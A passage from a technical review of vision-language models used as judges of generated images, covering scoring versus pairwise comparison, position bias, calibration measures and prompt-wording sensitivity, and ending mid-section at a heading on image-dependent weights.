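In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of written answers, both by scoring each answer on its own and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, but in the study's main data it used only about 20 different values. The two scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while GPT-5 declared a tie in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. With ties counted as half correct, accuracy was 60.5% for scoring and 80.6% for direct comparison.

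GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in more than 3,600 of the pairs where one was better according to the reference labels. When it compared these same answers directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of them apart. The answers were text, and the size of the effect may differ for images. Still, this is good evidence that comparison's advantage doesn't come only from how researchers count ties.

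#### Open and proprietary models

Li and colleagues also conclude that comparison lets small open models outperform the best proprietary ones, but their test doesn't show which models are better judges, because the proprietary models only gave scores and ties counted as errors. On EditScore-Bench, GLM 4.6V Flash reached 87.2%, against 75.5% for GPT-5, 72.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-4.1. The order reverses when both sides compare pictures. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.8% for GPT-5 and 62.0% for Qwen3-VL 8B on the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

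### What comparison gives up

A comparison shows which of two pictures is better, but not whether either is good. Even if both pictures have the cup on the wrong side, a judge that must choose will name a winner. Elo ratings have the same limit because they are calculated from comparisons. Adding 500 points to every generator's rating wouldn't change how often each is predicted to beat the others, so a rating of 1200 doesn't show how often a generator's pictures are usable.

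Win counts also don't show how much better one image is than the other, which is why *WeGenBench* uses average scores. Suppose one generator's pictures deserve 8 out of 10 on eight prompts and 1 on the other two, and a rival's deserve 7 on all ten. The first generator wins 80% of the comparisons, but its average is 6.6 and the rival's is 7. A company that must avoid showing customers a ruined picture should choose the rival.

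This argument assumes that a judge's scores mean something in absolute terms. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested that with three VLMs that rated answers to questions about images. A range around the judge's score had to cover roughly three quarters of the scale from 1 to 5 to include the human score 90% of the time. The judges often gave about 3 to answers that people rated 1. Part of this uncertainty came from the human ratings, since each answer had only one. On image captions that several people had rated, the ranges were 4.5 times narrower. The judges didn't rank very well either, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.46.

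#### Cost

A pointwise judge needs 14 calls to score 14 generators on one prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 182. Jiang and colleagues point out that most of these calls only have to be made once, because adding a new generator only requires comparing it with the existing ones. A leaderboard can also skip some pairings, since Elo ratings can be fitted without all of them.

The number of comparisons is a bigger problem in training, where the generator keeps producing new pictures. Bai and colleagues train generators with groups of up to 24 pictures for the same prompt. A group of 24 requires 24 scores or 276 comparisons, or 552 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each picture with only a few others would take less computation, but its reward would then depend on which pictures it was compared with. This helps explain why pointwise judges are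 still used. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains its generator with a VLM that scores every picture from 0 to 10 on several criteria and is instructed not to rank or compare images.

#### Cycles

Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose a judge prefers whichever picture is better on two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
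|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the prompt | A | B | C |
| Beauty | B | C | A |
| Realism | C | A | B |

Comparing images in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge rates images on fit to the prompt, realism and beauty, and prefers whichever image is better on two of the three. Image A can beat B on fit and realism, B can beat C on fit and beauty, and C can beat A on beauty and realism. Each verdict is reasonable, but no image is best, and the winner of a knockout tournament depends on which two are compared first. Elo can't represent such a cycle, so three generators that always beat one another this way get equal fitted ratings. Scoring each image separately avoids cycles because numbers have a fixed order.

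Judges of text can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that such cycles are common even with GPT-4, and that earlier attempts to prevent them by changing the prompt had little success. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other, so that an answer with a lower score wins the comparison. How often this happens with generated images remains unclear.

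#### Forced choices

A judge that must pick a winner will do so even when two images are equally good. Allowing ties would avoid this, but Li and colleagues forbid them because they found that Qwen3-VL 8B overused the option, a tendency they call "laziness bias". When ties were allowed, the model declared one in nearly 40% of the pairs for which people had a clear preference, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 83.9% to 54.9%.

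Here too, each tie counted as an error. When the judge chose an image, it was right about 89% of the time, and half credit for ties would raise its accuracy to about 74%. The test also left out the pairs that people had called ties, where a forced choice does the most harm. The judge declared a tie in 65% of those pairs, so its ties carried some information. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly finds that, for judges of text, a tie is appropriate when people have no clear preference but loses information when they do.

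Li and colleagues still record a tie when swapping the two images' positions changes the judge's verdict, which identifies some of the evenly matched pairs. However, the verdict can also change because the judge favors one position.

### Repairs to pointwise scoring

A VLM's scores sometimes agree with people's ratings about as well as people agree with one another. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 168 pictures made from several reference images, and its average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.80 between two people's ratings. *ImagenWorld* (2026) also found this level of agreement, except on visual defects, where the VLM was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

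Such correlations across many prompts are the wrong test for best-of-N selection, because they can be high even if the judge is poor at choosing between pictures made for the same prompt. A judge's scores will correlate with people's if it merely gives lower scores on harder prompts. In Landesberg's main experiment, which used text answers, the correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers gave just 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

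Several methods try to make scores finer. Luo and colleagues widened the scale from 0–10 to 0–25, which raised the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter reward model from 60.5% to 65.9%. A 0–30 scale was worse. Having the model write its reasons before the score accounted for 3.8 points of that 65.9%. Averaging four runs raised accuracy to 72.7%, a much larger gain than Hu and colleagues got from majority votes over repeated comparisons. One likely reason is that an average can fall between two whole numbers, which breaks ties that the benchmark would count as errors.

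Another method extends VQAScore from a single "Yes" to all the possible ratings and averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the score is 3.4. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) scored edited images from such probabilities and found that the distribution of scores was closer to that of people's scores than the distributions from the other methods it tested.

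Bai and colleagues train their model on comparisons, but in use it scores each picture separately. The nine-billion-parameter model first writes a checklist for the picture, answers each point with yes or no, and then gives a score. In training, it scores each picture of a pair eight times without seeing the other. A score for the preferred picture earns a reward if it is above the other picture's average by a set margin, and a score for the other picture earns one if it is below the preferred picture's average by that margin. A larger gap earns no extra reward. When the researchers used a reward that kept growing with the gap, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale.

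On the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, this training cut the share of tied scores from 56.6% to 20.7%. Accuracy, counting each tie as half correct, rose from 53.5% to 63.9%. The untrained model gets 64.5% on the same pairs, apparently by comparing the two images directly, so the training made scoring about as accurate as comparing. On editing pairs, the trained model reached 58.2%, below the 62.0% that the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B gets by comparing.

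## The order in which candidates are shown

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an image because of its place in the order, regardless of what the image shows. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described this bias in language models that compare written answers, and most of those models favored the first answer. Vision-language models that compare images have it too. Repeating a query many times in the same order may not reveal the bias at all, because a judge that always picks the first image gives the same verdict every time.

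### Reversals and slot preference

In the basic test, the judge sees the same pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. Suppose the picture with the misplaced cup comes first, the correct one comes second, and the judge answers "second". After the swap, it should answer "first". If it answers "second" again, it has chosen the picture with the misplaced cup.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, measure stability under a swap as

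S = (1/N) Σ 1[ J(x₂, x₁) = m(J(x₁, x₂)) ]

Here J(x₁, x₂) is the verdict when image x₁ comes first, and m swaps "first" and "second" but leaves a tie unchanged. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pairs. The order reversal rate is 1 − S, although some studies count only changes from one winner to the other.

Slot preference is the share of verdicts that go to a particular slot. With two images shown in both orders and no ties, an unbiased judge picks the first slot 50% of the time. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders for some pairs and the second slot in both orders for equally many others also scores 50%, so a balanced slot preference doesn't rule out a judge that often changes its verdict when the images are swapped.

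In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), two sizes of Qwen3-VL picked the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts, with each set of images shown in three rotated orders. The 4B model picked the first image in 49% of calls, against 28% expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order on 60% of prompts. Replacing the image labels A to D with arbitrary codes didn't remove the preference for the first image. The 8B model picked the first image in only 27% of calls, but its choice changed with the order on 43% of prompts.

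The slot a model prefers can also differ between tasks. When GPT-4o-mini compared written summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favored the second slot in 83% of the cases where order affected the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Correcting for the bias measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

If the judge also says how much better the winner is, two verdicts are enough to estimate its preference and its bias separately. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this for judges of text, with verdicts from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better):

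v₁ = q + b and v₂ = −q + b

so q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2

The verdict v₁ comes from the original order and v₂ from the swapped one. Swapping the images reverses the sign of the preference q but leaves the slot bias b unchanged. Suppose the judge answers +2 when the correct cup picture comes first and +1 when the other one does. Then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the judge slightly prefers the correct picture, but the slot has three times as much influence. Under this model, swapping the images changes the winner whenever b is larger than q in absolute value. The model assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that preference and bias add together.

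### Swapping compared with asking again

Huang and colleagues collected 616 pairs of edits, with both edits in a pair made from the same picture and instruction. To separate the effect of order from random variation, they had five judges compare each pair in one order, in the swapped order, and again with an identical query. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it.

When the same query was repeated, judges reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts. Every judge reversed more verdicts when the images were swapped. Qwen3.5 had the highest rates, reversing 60.9% after a swap and 10.5% after a repeated query. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% after a swap and 1.2% after a repeated query. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the reversals in these two models.

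The table gives each judge's stability under a swap, along with its results in the original order alone:

| Judge | Same verdict after a swap (%) | Pairs given a winner, original order (%) | Accuracy on those pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9 | 83.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6 | 92.7 | 84.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6 | 97.7 | 87.8 |
| VIEScore (run on GPT-4o) | 68.8 | 94.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.2 | 98.1 | 49.9 |

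Qwen3.5's verdict changed on 64.8% of pairs by this measure. This is slightly more than the 60.9% above, probably because that figure leaves out changes to or from a tie. Qwen3.5 is an extreme case, since its accuracy was no better than guessing and the other four judges' verdicts changed on only 10% to 31% of pairs.

Ties may explain part of Gemini's lead in stability. A judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable but useless. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about the same problem in judges that decide whether a simulated agent has completed its task. Gemini named no winner in 16% of pairs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 named the same winner in both orders more often than Gemini did, in 81% of pairs compared with 77%.

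Reversals can be much more common on other material. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had six open VLMs compare AI-made posters, logos and other designs in both orders. The reversal rate ranged from 44% for Gemma 3 27B to 87% for Kimi-VL-A3B. It fell with size in the Qwen3-VL family, from 78% at 4B to 68% at 8B and 46% at 32B. But all three Qwen3-VL models agreed with the majority of five professional designers on 53% to 54% of pairs, so the larger models were more consistent without being more accurate.

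### How order changes measured accuracy

Suppose a judge picks the first image on 40% of pairs, whatever the images show. On the other 60% it decides by content and is right 90% of the time, which gives it correct verdicts on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all pairs. The position-based verdicts are all right if the better image always comes first, which raises the judge's accuracy to 94%, and all wrong if it always comes second, which leaves accuracy at 54%. Averaged over both orders, accuracy is 74%.

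This gives a general rule for judges that must pick a winner. When a verdict reverses, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on such pairs is always 50% over both orders. If r is the reversal rate and a is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

accuracy over both orders = (1 − r) × a + r / 2

Two judges can therefore both reach 74% accuracy for very different reasons. One might never reverse and be wrong on 26% of pairs. Another might reverse on 52% and be right on all the others. Swapping the images would reveal the second judge's errors but not the first's. Multimodal RewardBench 2 reports only the combined accuracy, so Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on text-to-image pairs doesn't show how many of its errors come from order.

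In an older result from *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 55.28% of comparisons when the better edit was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses this kind of gap between the two orders to measure position bias. The gap of about five points means that swapping the edits affected at least about 5% of pairs. The true share could be far higher, because pairs on which the judge picks the left edit in both orders cancel out pairs on which it picks the right edit in both orders.

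Order can also distort a leaderboard. Suppose the judge from the example compares two equally good generators and is always shown the same one's image first. That generator wins the 40% of pairs decided by position and half of the rest, or 70% in total, which corresponds to a lead of about 147 Elo points. Using more prompts wouldn't correct this error, because it is systematic.

### Whether reversals gather on near-ties

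The formula with q and b predicts that reversals happen mostly on pairs where the judge has only a weak preference. These reversals would do little harm if the two images were always almost equally good, but people may strongly prefer one of them. For example, a judge that overlooks the cup's position may have almost no preference between the correct picture and the wrong one, so its choice would depend on the order in which they are shown.

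The most direct evidence comes from Seo, who had human ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each image fitted its prompt. The 4B judge's choice changed with the order on 62.8% of prompts when the candidates' ratings were closest together, and on 53.6% when they were furthest apart. For the prompt "Chilean family lunch, children eagerly finishing homemade pastel de choclo", people rated the three images 0, 0.5 and 0.83, but the judge picked whichever came first.

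How close the candidates are therefore matters, but only a little. However, Seo measured the gap between the best and worst candidates. The two best images may have been close even when this gap was wide, so some changes between them may have been harmless. On average, though, the 4B judge's changes weren't harmless. On the prompts where its choice varied, the images it picked in the original order were rated 0.03 lower than a random choice would be.

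The reversal rate also depends on how close the test pairs are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* measured position bias on deliberately similar pairs, in which one model had written both answers to the same question. The designers in *TASTE* split three to two on 47% of pairs, which may be one reason for the high reversal rates there. Neither set of pairs shows how often a judge would reverse its choice when one picture is clearly better.

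### Remedies and their costs

#### Random order

Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the order at random for each pair. This needs no extra calls and stops the bias from favoring one generator, but the individual verdicts remain just as unreliable. If people prefer generator A's picture to generator B's in 60% of pairs, the judge from the example will give A about 55% of the wins.

#### Both orders

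Showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls. Hu and colleagues count the two verdicts separately, while Li and colleagues treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. For a judge that must pick a winner, both methods give the same average score, and a judge that always picks the first image scores 50%. Hu and colleagues list the larger sample as an advantage, but two verdicts on the same pair provide less information than verdicts on two different pairs.

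For ranking generators, the extra calls may be more useful on new prompts. In the example, judging each of 1,000 pairs once, in random order, gives A's win rate a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Judging the same pairs in both orders reduces this to 2.4 points, but using those 2,000 calls on 2,000 different pairs, each in random order, reduces it to 2.2. Running both orders makes more sense when new pairs are hard to get, or when the individual verdict matters, as it does in best-of-N selection.

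With more than two candidates, the judge can vote over several orders. Seo measured a judge's gain as the rating of the chosen image minus the average rating of the candidates. Voting over three orders raised the 4B judge's gain from 0.039 to 0.065, out of a possible 0.199, but increased the time per decision from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds. Even with voting, this small judge did no better than picking the image with the highest CLIP similarity, a much simpler method that doesn't depend on order and gained 0.069.

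#### Keeping only consistent verdicts

A stricter rule keeps a verdict only if the judge names the same winner in both orders. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Judge | Pairs kept (%) | Accuracy on those pairs (%) | Change from original order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 91.4 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8 | 89.0 | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.4 | 92.8 | +5.0 |
| VIEScore | 63.5 | 82.7 | +10.1 |
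| Qwen3.5 | 31.1 | 36.7 | −13.2 |

The rise for the first four judges came from removing pairs on which a judge is right half the time by definition, along with some on which one order produced a tie. The rule didn't correct any verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found a similar difference for four judges of text, which were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict didn't reverse and 47% to 51% of those where it did.

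A consistent verdict can also be wrong. In almost two thirds of the pairs where Qwen3.5 named the same winner both times, it chose the edit that people had rejected.

A looser version of the rule also accepts a winner if the other order produced a tie. Under this version, GPT-5.5 decided 87.0% of pairs, with an accuracy of 88.4%. This recovers much of the lost coverage with little loss of accuracy, but pairs whose winner changes with the order still have no verdict.

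The pairs that remain may also be the easy ones. In *TASTE*, judges agreed with designers on 55% to 66% of consistent verdicts, and the judges that reversed most often tended to have the highest accuracy on them, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across six models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these judges perceive images better when they do commit to a choice. But a strongly biased judge may give consistent verdicts only when the difference between two images is obvious, which would leave it with easier pairs than other judges. Accuracy on consistent verdicts can therefore make the most biased judges look better than they are unless the share of pairs kept is also reported.

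Seo's results show that keeping a choice only when the judge picks the same image in every order can discard good choices as well as bad ones. The 4B judge picked the same image in all three orders on 40% of prompts, where its gain was 0.141. It did worse than random on the rejected prompts, so discarding those choices made sense. But the 8B judge's choices on its rejected prompts still beat a random choice by 0.068. Seo argues that the prompts kept for the 4B judge weren't easier, because their candidates differed more in quality and so left more room for error. However, larger differences are also easier to notice, so the kept prompts may still have been easier.

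Adding a second judge that sees the images in the same order can't replace swapping the order, because two judges that favor the same slots will often agree for that reason alone. When Seo kept only the prompts on which the 4B judge agreed with a smaller model that also favored early slots, the chosen images were worse than ones picked at random.

#### Training and other checks

Training can reduce position bias. *VisionQ* (2026) trained a judge to compare the outputs of computer vision methods. When the researchers changed the positions of the outputs, the trained judge chose the same output as before on 58% of questions, compared with 37% for the untrained model.

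*Will the Judge Flip?* tries to avoid the second call by using a text judge's internal activations from one order to predict whether swapping the candidates would change its verdict. These predictions are better than ones based on the judge's visible output and other external features, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a judge through an API usually don't provide.

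*Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of generated mobile apps, reports a position bias of 23.3% in pairwise comparison and instead has the judge rank all the candidates in one call. It adds a reference design that should rank first and repeats the call if the judge ranks it lower. Ranking all the candidates together takes far fewer calls than comparing every pair in both orders, and the reference catches a judge that is guessing. But because the reference is meant to be the clear winner, a judge can rank it first and still be influenced by order when ranking the other candidates.

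## Calibration and the wording of the instruction

Swapping the order of two images exposes some unreliable verdicts but misses mistakes that a judge makes in both orders. A reliable measure of the judge's confidence could catch some of these. Developers could then accept high-confidence verdicts and have people check the rest.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

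P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration measures how closely a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much use. It is better calibrated than a far more accurate judge that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested language models on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller calibration error, 0.059 against Gemini's 0.115. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

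Calibration is also separate from how much of the score scale a judge uses. When Kumar and colleagues had VLMs rate answers to questions about images from 1 to 5, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave mostly 4s, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give 1s and 5s. Gemini's token probabilities were still badly calibrated. It put a probability above 0.99 on a single score in 83% of cases, but its scores matched the human ratings only 32% of the time overall. Some mismatches reflect noise in the human ratings, but a calibrated judge would have accounted for that noise by assigning lower probabilities.

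### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

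ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, and N is the total. The result is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any group, here 0.20. MCE matters to a developer who relies on the judge's most confident verdicts, because in this example those are the overconfident ones.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

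Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence and oᵢ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct verdict costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The 100 verdicts average 0.245, which is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in deciding which verdicts to check. The judge in the example is right on 65 of the 100 pairs, so its ECE would be 0 if it reported 65% confidence every time. To be useful for checking, confidence needs to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant confidence gives 0.5, and the judge in the example gets only 0.55.

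ECE also depends on how hard the pairs are. A judge that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on pairs where it is right 85% of the time, and 0.25 on pairs where it is right 65% of the time. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore relies mainly on plots of accuracy against confidence. These plots also show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. ECE does not, because it ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

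### Where a judge's confidence comes from

A VLM that must answer "A" or "B" computes a probability for each before it writes the letter. Researchers can use these token probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. If the model gives A a probability of 0.97, its confidence in A is 97%. This method needs no extra calls to the model, but not every provider discloses the probabilities.

Researchers can instead ask any model for its confidence as a percentage. They can also repeat the question and count the answers, so that eight answers out of ten for A mean 80% confidence.

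#### Token probabilities and stated percentages

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several kinds of confidence in judges of written answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated percentage | 0.114 | 0.450 |
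| Agreement between the two orders | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Token probabilities averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |

The stated percentage has the lowest ECE, but it doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.50 across four judges and three datasets. A judge would produce this pattern if it stated nearly the same number every time and that number was close to its average accuracy.

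Token probabilities were too high but still informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.80. Averaging them over both orders improved ECE and AUROC in all 12 combinations. For example, if a judge prefers an answer with probability 0.95 when it comes first but only 0.10 when it comes second, the average of 0.525 correctly marks the verdict as a toss-up, while the first order alone would make it look almost certain. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where language models judged the relevance of texts, confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of the pairs with contradictory verdicts.

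Landesberg, by contrast, recommends asking for a probability. On 490 pairs of written answers, the average gap between probability and outcome was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Stated probabilities near the ends of the scale were informative in that test. When the stated probability that answer A was better averaged 0.88, A was better 76% of the time, and when it averaged 0.17, A was better 12% of the time. Stated probabilities in the middle were less useful, since A was better only 46% of the time when the average was 0.69. The results may differ because Landesberg asked for the probability that A was better, whereas Badshah and colleagues asked for the judge's confidence in its own verdict.

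Most evidence from VLMs is against relying on their stated confidence. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) found that stated confidence matched correctness less well than token probabilities or the consistency of repeated answers did. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) changed parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before stating its confidence. The model's confidence in what it had seen stayed nearly the same in 64% to 73% of cases. Training meant to improve calibration raised this to 70% to 79%, so the stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

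Changing how the prompt asks for a confidence score gives mixed results. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tried six strategies on multimodal models and found overconfidence with all of them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.168 to 0.070 on one benchmark but made another model's calibration worse.

Token probabilities can fail to reveal errors too. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found them useful for detecting errors when images were mildly degraded. In very dark images, however, accuracy collapsed while the probabilities stayed high. A model judging generated images might also assign high probabilities to wrong answers about details it can't make out.

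#### Repeating the question

Measuring a judge's confidence by how often it repeats a verdict doesn't reveal mistakes that it makes every time, like those that limited Hu and colleagues' majority votes. On pairs where the judge makes such mistakes, this measure would show high confidence in the wrong verdict.

Asking in different words works better than asking the same thing again. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, had GPT-4o choose a true description of an image from four options, two of which were true. They compared the AUROC of several kinds of confidence on two datasets:

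| Source of confidence | VL-CheckList | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one query | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Frequency over ten identical queries | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Frequency over ten reworded queries | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Average token probability, ten identical queries | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average token probability, ten reworded queries | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Repeating the same query ten times gave a confidence estimate almost no better than a single token probability, while rewording the query ten times gave a better estimate on both datasets. A mistake that depends on a particular wording persists when the query is repeated but may disappear when it is reworded. Liu and colleagues also found that using a single wording inflates confidence most when the model's true uncertainty is high, and these are the cases a developer most needs to find.

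None of these signals is dependable alone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Frequency had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. With so few questions, these differences may be due to chance.

### How much the wording matters

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on ten questions about written answers, using two instructions with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini reached the same majority verdict under both instructions on only eight questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven. Each majority verdict came from 20 trials, so random variation between single runs doesn't easily explain the changes.

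*JudgeSense* (2026) measures this sensitivity as the share of items on which a judge of text makes the same decision under two wordings of the instruction. As in tests of order, running the judge again with the original instruction shows how much of the disagreement is random.

The largest measured effect for judges of generated images comes from Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*. They used GPT-4o as the judge and wrote 100 instructions that all asked which of two pictures was better. The test pictures came from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences with nine pictures for each of 400 prompts. This gives 36 pairs per prompt, or 14,400 in total.

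The main setting used ten randomly drawn phrasings of the instruction. With a phrasing chosen at random, the judge's choice matched the human preference on 66.7% of pairs. With the phrasing that did best on 20 pairs with known human preferences, it matched on 81.2% of the test pairs. This 14.5-point gap is larger than the gap of about ten points between GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

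With only twenty labels, a phrasing with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score 70% or 90%. The selection still worked, probably because some phrasings were so bad that even a small test could rule them out.

The random phrasing's confidence was worse than its accuracy suggests, with an ECE of 0.260 and a Brier score of 0.271. A judge that always reported 50% would have had a better Brier score, 0.25, without being able to choose between the pictures.

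#### Wording or something else

Some of the phrasings also reversed the order of the inputs or changed the answer labels from letters to numbers, so position bias may account for part of the 14.5 points. Others gave the judge a persona, such as a photographer or an art historian, which may direct its attention to different qualities. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists role framing, along with grammar and the presentation of criteria, among six ways that instructions for text judges differ.

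In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) kept more of these features fixed. They asked seven VLMs whether an input was safe or unsafe, using 15 instructions that all set the same task, used the same two labels and asked for the answer first. The probability that a model gave to "unsafe" for the same input still varied between instructions, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. Some instructions also allowed an explanation after the answer, but 87% of the variance was between instructions with the same output format. Wording alone can therefore have a large effect, at least on this task.

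The models were also overconfident. With a typical instruction, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. They more often misclassified the inputs whose probabilities varied most between instructions, so disagreement between phrasings is a sign that a judgment may be wrong.

An instruction can also change a verdict through its content, for example by naming criteria or making a false claim about a picture. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) changed both content and wording. In each of up to five rounds, a language model read descriptions of up to ten pictures the judge had scored wrongly and proposed a revised instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's exact agreement with human ratings on ImageReward pictures rose from 25% to 34%. Its accuracy on SeeTRUE, a test of whether a picture matches a text, rose from 75%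 to 82%. Because content and wording changed together, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from wording.

### Combining several phrasings

Instead of looking for one good phrasing, a developer can combine the answers to several. Slyman and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

#### A plain average

The simplest method asks the judge about the same pair with N phrasings and averages the probabilities:

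p(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | x, a)

Here x is the pair of pictures, y is a verdict, and a is a phrasing. Suppose the correct picture of the cup gets probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 under three phrasings. The average is 0.65, so the correct picture is still chosen, but the disagreement between phrasings lowers the confidence.

Averaging the probabilities from different phrasings helps most with confident mistakes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures these as −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. The three phrasings have NLLs of 0.05, 0.11 and 2.30, which average 0.82. Their average probability is 0.65, which has an NLL of only 0.43. Because −ln p is convex, the NLL of the averaged probability is never higher than the average NLL of the phrasings, though it can be higher than that of the best phrasing.

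#### Weights learned from a few labels

A plain average gives a bad phrasing as much weight as a good one. The Bayesian method, which Tonolini and colleagues first developed for text, learns a weight w_a for each phrasing from M labeled pairs. It chooses the weights, which must add up to 1, to maximize

Σ_a w_a Σ_j ln p(y_j* | x_j, a) − Σ_a w_a ln w_a

where y_j* is the human preference on pair j. The first part favors phrasings that gave high probabilities to the right answers. The second part is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when all phrasings count equally, so it stops one phrasing from taking all the weight without strong evidence.

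The solution has a simple form. Each phrasing's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the right answers:

w_a ∝ Π_j p(y_j* | x_j, a)

Suppose one phrasing gives the right answer a typical probability of 0.75 and another 0.70. After 20 labeled pairs, the ratio of their weights is (0.75/0.70)²⁰, or about 4, so the better phrasing gets 80% of the weight. After 50 pairs it gets 97%. With enough labels, this method is therefore almost the same as picking one phrasing and loses most of the benefit of averaging.

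#### Weights that depend on the image

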